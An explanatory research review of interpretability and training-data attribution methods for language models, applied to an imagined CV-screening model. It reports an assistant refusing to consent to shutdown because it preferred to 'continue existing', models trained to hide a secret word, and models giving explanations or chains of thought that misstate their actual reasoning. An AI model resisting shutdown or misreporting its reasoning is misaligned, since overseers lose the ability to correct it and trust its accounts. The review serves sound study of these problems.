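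The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature that works like an entry in a memorized addition table, which feeds one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

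The model's claim that it carried the one matches neither path. The researchers traced the answer again within the conversation where it made that claim, and found the same features as before. They attribute this to the model learning to add separately from learning to describe addition. In their account, it learned the description by imitating explanations in its training data, where people carry the one, while training shaped the adding circuit only to get the right answer. A screening model has presumably read many recruiters' reasons for rejecting people, and could give one that has just as little to do with how it reached its own decision.

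The addition-table feature was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In one list of academic references, it was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is much better evidence than a label alone, because the label correctly predicted the effect of the replacement in a setting unrelated to how they found the feature.

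A medical example is closer to a hiring decision. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem that the model had also represented.

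These examples are the successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The medical case had textbook symptoms and one obvious diagnosis, whereas a CV contains dozens of weak cues. Each graph also explains only one token. That works for a model that answers "reject" at once, but explaining a verdict at the end of a long chain of thought would require a graph for every token that mattered.

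### Turning activations into text

Reading features and graphs takes time and expertise, so researchers have started to train language models to do it. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, they add the activation they want to know about, $v$, to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder, scaled to match it in size:

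$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle then answers in words. It was trained on about a million example questions with known answers. Some are about the instructions the model had received, some are yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and the rest are about which words came just before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. In one task, the model gave hints about a word that it never wrote. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On another secret, the oracle led by only 59% to 52%. The oracle can therefore recover information that appears nowhere in the text, but it was not trained to express uncertainty and often answers when it has little evidence.

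An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. Activations carry a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that, as anyone reading it could. Suppose the auditor asks whether a career gap counted against the applicant, a question that already suggests the answer. The oracle could infer from the activation that the CV has a gap and say yes because recruiters dislike gaps.

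In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the problem by training on a different kind of question. They split a model's chain of thought in two, gave the oracle the activations from the first part, and asked about something in the second part that the first part's text doesn't reveal. This and other changes raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still invent things frequently, though asking repeatedly helps. On a version of the hidden-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases. Bauer and colleagues add that in many settings one could learn as much by reading the chain of thought.

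Natural-language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. The verbalizer, $AV$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor, $AR$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

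$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim AV(h)$$

The idea is that if another network can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain much of the same information. The finished systems account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, so a fair amount is still missing from the descriptions.

That formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start them off on summaries written by another Claude model and penalize drift from that style. When they paraphrased the finished descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they don't seem to depend much on a private code. False statements are a bigger problem. For example, the verbalizer's description of a text about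 Korean history falsely stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. The rate of false claims hardly changed during training.

Those checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. Claims about what the model "suspects" or "plans" are harder to verify, and the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Interventions can help test such claims. The researchers took a description produced while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words. They then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction, and the poem switched to the new rhyme about half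 the time.

The descriptions have been most useful as a source of hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before the model replied. This led the team to find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. For the payroll tool, a description that kept mentioning "long absence from work" would be a good reason to edit the gap and count the results. It wouldn't replace that experiment, because Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to help an AI agent predict the effects of such edits.

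### Building the model to be understood

The alternative is to build a model whose internal steps already have names. A concept bottleneck model does this in two stages:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

A network $g$ reads the input $x$ and estimates a list of named concepts $\hat c$, and a simple function $f$ computes the answer from those estimates alone. For the payroll job, $g$ could be a language model that reads the CV and fills in years of payroll experience, relevant certificates and months out of work, and $f$ could be the scorecard from the start of this report. The applicant could check every entry against her CV, correct any mistakes and recalculate the decision, though it would still be unclear how $g$ arrived at each entry.

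Koh and colleagues, who brought the approach into modern deep learning in 2020, found that the loss in accuracy depends on the task. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays, but it reduced accuracy by two or three percentage points in identifying bird species from photographs. The loss is likely to be larger when the list of concepts, which someone has to write, leaves out something useful. If an employer forgets to include "managed a payroll migration", the model cannot take it into account.

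Bottlenecks can also leak. If $g$ outputs the chance that the applicant has a certificate as 0.63 rather than yes or no, the model can learn to encode other information in the extra digits, such as the name of her college. This makes the model more accurate, but the label "certificate" no longer describes what the number contains. Rounding the estimates to yes or no limits the leak but usually loses some of that accuracy.

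A model needs more than a short list of concepts to write free text. When generating text, Sun and colleagues' concept bottleneck language models therefore pass some information through unnamed units, and additional training keeps the named concepts out of those units. The models need no such bypass for ordinary text classification, where their accuracy was close to that of a standard model. Steerling-8B, which the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies a similar design on a larger scale. It computes each token from tens of thousands of concepts named in advance, a larger set of concepts that it learns during training, and a remainder that neither set covers. Guide Labs says the model has roughly 90% of the capability of existing models.

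Someone has to name the discovered concepts after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the remainder stays unnamed. If a model of this kind rejected the payroll applicant, an auditor could inspect the share of "reject" that came from named concepts. The auditor would still want to know how large the rest was, and whether it differed between the applicants the model rejected and those it chose to interview.

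## Tracing an output to the training data

The methods so far take the trained model as given. They might show an auditor that a career gap lowers an applicant's chances, and roughly where in the network this happens, but not why the model treats gaps that way. The model learned this from its training data, perhaps from recruiters' blog posts or from old hiring decisions that the employer used to adapt the model. Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples responsible by estimating how the output would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data or had counted for more.

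The direct way to measure how a training example affects an output is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example takes one training run per example. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate this effect from the trained model, without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning.

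### From a training example to an output

Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ is high when a model with weights $\theta$ gives example $z$ a low probability. At the minimum, the average loss has zero slope in every direction. If someone now gives $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the slope at the old weights becomes $\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the weights have to move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature matrix $H$, or Hessian, which describes how the slope changes with each small step:

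$$H\,\Delta\theta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Delta\theta=-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Let $f$ be the log-probability of the output that needs explaining. Its gradient $\nabla f$ converts a movement of the weights into a change in the output, so the influence of $z$, per unit of extra weight, is:

$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

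Removing $z$ amounts to giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the log-probability should change by about $-\mathcal I(z)/n$. A positive score means the output would have been less likely without $z$.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose it predicts the same salary for every payroll clerk, and its ten training salaries average £30,000 and one of them is £48,000 (invented figures). With half the squared error as the loss, $H$ is 1, and the formula gives a fall of £1,800 in the prediction when the high salary is removed. Retraining lowers it by £2,000. If two of the ten salaries were £48,000 and both were removed, the formula would give a fall of £3,600, but retraining would lower the prediction by £4,500. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn of this problem when groups are removed and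 add a correction, which they tested on linear models.

In a real network, $H$ accounts for the other examples. Removing one example hardly matters if many others constrain the same weights, but it can matter a lot if few do. Koh and Liang checked the formula by repeatedly retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits, leaving out a different image each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

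### Why the curvature matrix needs approximating

$H$ has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers stop training large networks before that. Some directions may then have zero or negative curvature, which would make the formula meaningless.

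Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, dealt with both problems in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. They replaced $H$ with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. They then approximated that matrix using EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the layer's block of the matrix from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about a million each.

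With these changes, the scores instead estimate what would happen if someone trained the finished model a little more on $z$ while holding it close to its current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well this matches real training. They also left out the attention layers. In a test on a tiny model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving them out lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

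Even with the matrix solved, tracing an output requires a gradient for every training document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for one output would take about as much compute as pretraining. Both teams therefore searched only a sample and used each document's gradient for dozens of outputs.

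### What the models seemed to learn from

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training passages, so the outputs they studied did not look like copies of a handful of sources. The influential passages were more abstractly related to the output in larger models. Surprisingly, though, a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer.

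Ruis and colleagues measured how 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, and many of the top documents showed how to calculate a slope in code or formulas. They conclude that the models had learned procedures rather than answers.

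That reading is sensible, but the evidence covers three easy kinds of problem and only about 2.5 billion tokens of training data. Both studies also traced outputs to pretraining, not to later stages such as reinforcement learning.

### Deleting the data and training again

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times to check these scores is impractical, so the tests use small models or only the fine-tuning stage. Chance also complicates the tests. The starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

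In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) hold the randomness in training fixed and estimate how one specific model would have turned out with different data. Their method needs no curvature matrix. It works backward through every training step to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have changed the output. To test the method, they deleted random 1% subsets of the data, retrained on the rest, and compared predicted with actual losses. The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Two popular approximations, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than chance. MAGIC gets less accurate as more data is deleted, and it requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects.

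It is also expensive for more than a few outputs, since each one costs three to five times as much as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this by running the backward calculation on weighted mixtures of outputs and reconstructing the individual scores. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 chunks of children's stories, and tested predictions for 500 outputs against 300 retrained models. With 1% of the data removed, the correlations were:

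| Backward passes through training | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 500 (one for each output) | 0.995 |

So there is a real saving, but most of the accuracy goes with it.

The MAGIC result casts doubt on the earlier studies, which relied on EK-FAC. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes that several recent studies found only a weak match between influence scores and the effects of deleting or reweighting data. However, predicting the effect of a random deletion requires adding up thousands of tiny influences correctly, while finding the main sources of an output only requires getting the top of the ranking roughly right. When Ruis and colleagues removed EK-FAC's highest-ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained, accuracy fell significantly more than after a random deletion of the same size. Their rankings therefore probably contain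 useful information, even if the scores are poor predictions.

The usefulness of influence methods depends on what the model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with and without the sentences that could have taught them a grammatical pattern or a fact. They checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly for the outputs that depended on them. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. With a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two.

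Some of those sentences may be ranked correctly, because a model trained on many mentions of "Paris" is more likely to guess it. For facts with enough support in its data, removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%, so the models evidently learned or guessed many facts from other text.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on documents containing invented facts, which it could not have learned elsewhere. Repeating a fact across documents made attribution much less accurate. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question reduced TRAK's success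 rate to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues trace the failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the rest drown them out. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident:

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model already gives the crucial token a probability $p$ of 0.99, that token has a hundredth of the weight it would have under the log-odds loss. Switching to that loss and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The new loss also helped with real facts. When Yu and colleagues used TRAK to rank documents, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained the model, factual accuracy fell by 40% with the new loss and 8% with the old one, so the new ranking had found much more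 of what the model relied on.

### Passages that share the wording

An approach that takes less computation is to search the training data for the model's own words. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the rarest, and retrieves up to ten documents for each (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). An index sorted in advance lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a web page in the training data that contains the same words and judge whether the source is reliable.

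Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matches as causes. The model might have written the same sentence without training on the matching page, and a page that influenced the answer might not share any phrase with it.

Text matching and influence can suggest very different explanations of the same output, as an example from Grosse and colleagues shows. A user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, writing that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages included a news report, unrelated to AI or shutdown, about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". A text matcher could easily have picked the same report. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene from a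 science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer called Hal seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. The scene shares few words with the output. Matching would suggest that the assistant had combined stock phrases, while influence would suggest that it was imitating a character. Grosse and colleagues prefer the second explanation, but they could not retrain the model without the novel to confirm it.

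Adding data is an easier test than removing it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) takes one extra training step on a passage and measures how much more likely the model becomes to state a fact. The ten most influential passages raised the probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for passages chosen by BM25, a standard search formula for ranking documents by shared words. The influential passages also raised it more than sentences known to state the fact. But BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, as Sindlinger and colleagues note. It also did well throughout Yu and colleagues' tests, where the invented names were easy to search for.

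Exact matching is more fragile. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that when someone renames the variables in a piece of code, OLMoTrace matches only short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

### False facts, stereotypes and secret data

Suppose a model keeps telling applicants that a payroll certificate expires after two years, when it doesn't, and the claim appears on 400 pages of its training data. The developer should start with text matching, which finds the copies quickly. Influence scores can then help find pages that make the claim in other words. A single page's score is misleading here because removing that page leaves 399 others. The developer needs to estimate the effect of the whole group, then check the estimate by deleting the group and retraining at least a smaller model.

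Influence functions have a clearer advantage over text matching when the model has learned a stereotype, such as that people with career gaps are unreliable. Thousands of documents may imply this without sharing a sentence, so a text matcher has little to search for. The useful result would be a kind of document, such as recruitment advice from certain websites, rather than a list of individual documents. This is still partly unproven, because the best evidence that influence functions can find such diffuse sources comes from simple mathematics.

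Tracing is most practical when an employer has fine-tuned the screening model on a few thousand of its own past decisions. If the top-ranked examples are mostly rejections of people with gaps, the employer can remove those examples, fine-tune again and see how often the new model chooses "interview" for the same CVs. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether the difference is more than chance.

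Outsiders cannot use influence functions or text matching on the pretraining data of most commercial models, because the developers keep that data secret. A developer could run the search itself, but an auditor would have to trust the result. An employer that fine-tuned such a model through the developer's online service can still repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect decisions, since this requires only its own data and the model's answers. If the new model rejects applicants with employment gaps just as often, the pattern may well come from the pretraining data, and the employer cannot trace it further.

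## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers test an explanation by checking what it predicts, because nobody has a list of the true causes of a "reject" to compare it with. If the fourteen-month gap caused the rejection, taking it out of the CV should make "reject" less likely, and an auditor can check whether it does. A test like this can show that an explanation is wrong, but showing that one is right is much harder, because a different explanation might predict the same result.

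### Deleting the highlighted words

For attributions, the usual test is to delete the words that a tool has highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 that researchers still use. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the original answer given the whole prompt $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(x_R)$$

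Here $x\setminus R$ is the prompt without the highlighted words, and $x_R$ is the prompt with only those words left. For the payroll tool, the advertisement and the instruction would stay in both. Comprehensiveness measures how much the answer depends on the highlighted words, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much support the answer loses when only those words remain, so lower is better, despite the name.

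In an invented example, the model gives "reject" a probability of 0.80, and an attribution tool highlights twelve words, mostly about the gap in the CV. Removing these words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. Keeping only these words gives a probability of 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.08. Both scores look good because comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is low.

These scores mean little until the auditor repeats the test with random words. Deleting any twelve words makes a CV shorter and harder to follow, and the model may react to that. Suppose that deleting twelve random words lowers the probability to 0.70. Then about 0.10 of the 0.45 drop comes from deleting any twelve words, and about 0.35 comes from the choice of words. If the random deletion had lowered the probability to 0.38, only about 0.03 would come from the choice of words, and the same comprehensiveness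 score would be almost worthless as evidence. A single random set could also be unrepresentative, so the auditor should draw perhaps a hundred and count how many lower the probability as much as the highlighted words do.

Sufficiency also needs a control. A CV cut to twelve words is nearly blank, and a model may reject a nearly blank CV whichever words remain. If twelve random words also leave "reject" at 0.72, the good sufficiency score is no evidence about the gap. Even with controls, the model may process a CV with words removed differently from the original, a problem that *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises about both measures.

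### Keeping the same number of words

A tool that highlights sixty words will usually score higher on comprehensiveness than one that highlights twelve, because more of the CV is removed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a less obvious form of this error in "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These versions avoid having to decide how many words count as highlighted by blanking out each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score. In the sufficiency version, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying, so a method that gives high scores to everything leaves more of the text in place.

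On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most of the real attribution methods kept about 20. The random scores also got 0.132 on soft sufficiency (higher is better), while the six established methods in that comparison got between 0.032 and 0.089.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average over the $m$ words equals a fixed target $\pi$:

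$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text, and the test can run at shares from 5% to 95%. After the correction, random scores ranked last on average for sufficiency on both main models, but for corrected comprehensiveness they still ranked above three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other.

Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need the surrounding text to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. Either possibility is discouraging for explaining a decision about a two-page CV by highlighting twelve words. Methods that score whole sentences, such as ContextCite, may do better, but the comparison did not include them.

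### Why two tests can disagree

Two sound measures can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with one sentence from a film review and four attribution methods. One of the methods, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the effects of random deletions. Sufficiency ranked leave-one-out best and LIME worst. A second measure, the smallest share of top-ranked words whose deletion changes the verdict, ranked LIME best and leave-one-out worst.

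To find out which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues checked how often each one gave a better score to a real method's explanation than to random scores. They call this diagnosticity:

$$D(F)=P\big(F \text{ ranks } u \text{ above } v \,\mid\, u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big)$$

$F$ is the measure, $u$ is an explanation from a real method, and $v$ is a set of random scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and needed relatively few runs of the model, while measures based on flipping the verdict did worst. But telling a real explanation from random scores is an easy test. The check also assumes that the real methods are more faithful than chance, which Huang and Chan's results make less certain for language models.

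*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement isn't measurement error. A set of highlighted words could mean that the verdict depended on those words or that they were enough for the verdict, and each claim needs its own test. If a CV mentions the career gap in two places, highlighting only one can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, because the other mention still supports the verdict when the highlighted one is deleted. Numerical scores can be interpreted as a stronger claim, that they predict how much the output will change after any deletion. The infidelity measure tests this by averaging the squared error of those predictions.

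On this view, the right test depends on what someone will use the explanation for, and the law sometimes helps to settle the choice. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. According to the official interpretation of the rules, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Suppose an applicant's high card balances and a recent default would each have been enough for a denial. A notice that mentions only the balances would pass a sufficiency test despite leaving out the default. A comprehensiveness test would reveal the omission, because the model would still deny the loan if the balances were lowered.

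The rules also leave open which comparison to use. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with a reference profile of someone approved and using Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among factors such as credit history. The official interpretation gives two other examples: comparing the applicant with the average of those who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants. Someone whose income is typical of all applicants but low among those who passed might see income listed as a reason under one of these comparisons and not the other, and both notices could be accurate.

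A similar choice arises whenever a test removes part of an input, because something has to replace it. In an image, the replacement could be grey, noise or plausible content generated by software. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion tests is highly sensitive to this choice. An auditor who reports that one tool is more faithful than another should therefore say what replaced the deleted content and check that the ranking holds with a different replacement.

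### An untrained network as a control

Another kind of control changes the model instead of the words. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to test heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture mattered to a network. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and made the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the trained network's map, the trained network's map can't be showing what that network learned. They also compared maps from networks trained on real and shuffled labels.

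*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Their maps had looked convincing, and people had used them to judge what networks were doing.

The check can mislead when a picture contains a single object, because a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of that object, for different reasons. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check. So a failure on one set of pictures isn't enough to discard a method, and a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

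Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models of many sizes with random weights. In many settings, the features were about as easy to name automatically as features from trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well. So if an auditor finds a neatly named "career gap" feature in the screening model, the name alone is poor evidence that the model learned anything about career gaps. The feature may only reflect which words are in the CV.

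### Testing the tests for written reasons

The model's sentence about payroll software isn't part of the CV, so an auditor can't test it by deleting it. Researchers have devised other measures of faithfulness for written reasons and chains of thought, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests seven of them.

One study tested measures of faithfulness by changing facts in models, which produced explanations that were fairly certain to be unfaithful. For example, a model altered to treat Rihanna as a researcher should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, and so should a model altered to treat her as a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second, although both give the same answer. A good measure should give the explanation a higher score for the first model.

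Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures of faithfulness. One inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Others cut the chain of thought short, insert mistakes into it or replace it with dots. Across four tasks and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, all seven often did no better than guessing. Measures that gave a continuous score did better than those that gave only a yes or no. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava altered the models only by stating a new fact in the prompt, so the results depend on the models having used that fact.

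When the same two researchers defended chains of thought elsewhere, one of their tests was to make the model forget a reasoning step. That test also needs a control, because later work, recounted in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found that making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled text can change the scores substantially too. Sun and colleagues also trained models to score better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, but the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. A vendor that advertises a single faithfulness score has therefore probably not shown that its model's reasoning is faithful by other measures.

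### Predicting what an edit will do

Testing what an explanation lets someone predict is often more useful. Counterfactual simulatability, which Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's behaviour on edited prompts. The reader also has to make the predictions without the explanation, because anyone who knows how recruiters think could guess that removing a career gap would help an applicant. Only the improvement over such guesses counts in the explanation's favour.

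Most studies of this kind planted hints in the prompt, so the researchers knew in advance what to look for. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, with 30 new responses after each edit. A judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation. A complete investigation costs about $2.

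In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had apparently caused it.

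The other edits made this explanation more precise and ruled out some alternatives. Renaming one of the two parameters removed most of the errors, so the errors mostly depended on the two names appearing together. With "upper" and "lower" instead, the model was wrong 57% of the time. The error rate was 93% when the function stood alone, so the rest of the script wasn't the cause. Even a comment explaining what each parameter actually does only lowered the error rate to 73%.

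CHIVE also found misleading chains of thought without planting a hint. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An employer who asks a model to pick two applicants from a list should shuffle the list and ask again, even if the reasoning looks sensible.

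### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test tools that read activations. They turned each edit into a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured rate had moved by at least 50 points and false if it had moved by at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. With 30 responses per version, chance alone can shift the difference between two rates by about 25 points, so the gap between the thresholds helps keep the labels reliable. Renaming the randomNum parameters moved the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

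A second AI agent, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. These are the scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
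|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools did better than simply reading the conversation, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the model under study, and when more tool calls were allowed per claim. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success.

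The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to predict that the edit wouldn't matter. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The descriptions usually covered both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. The predictor consulted a description stating that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

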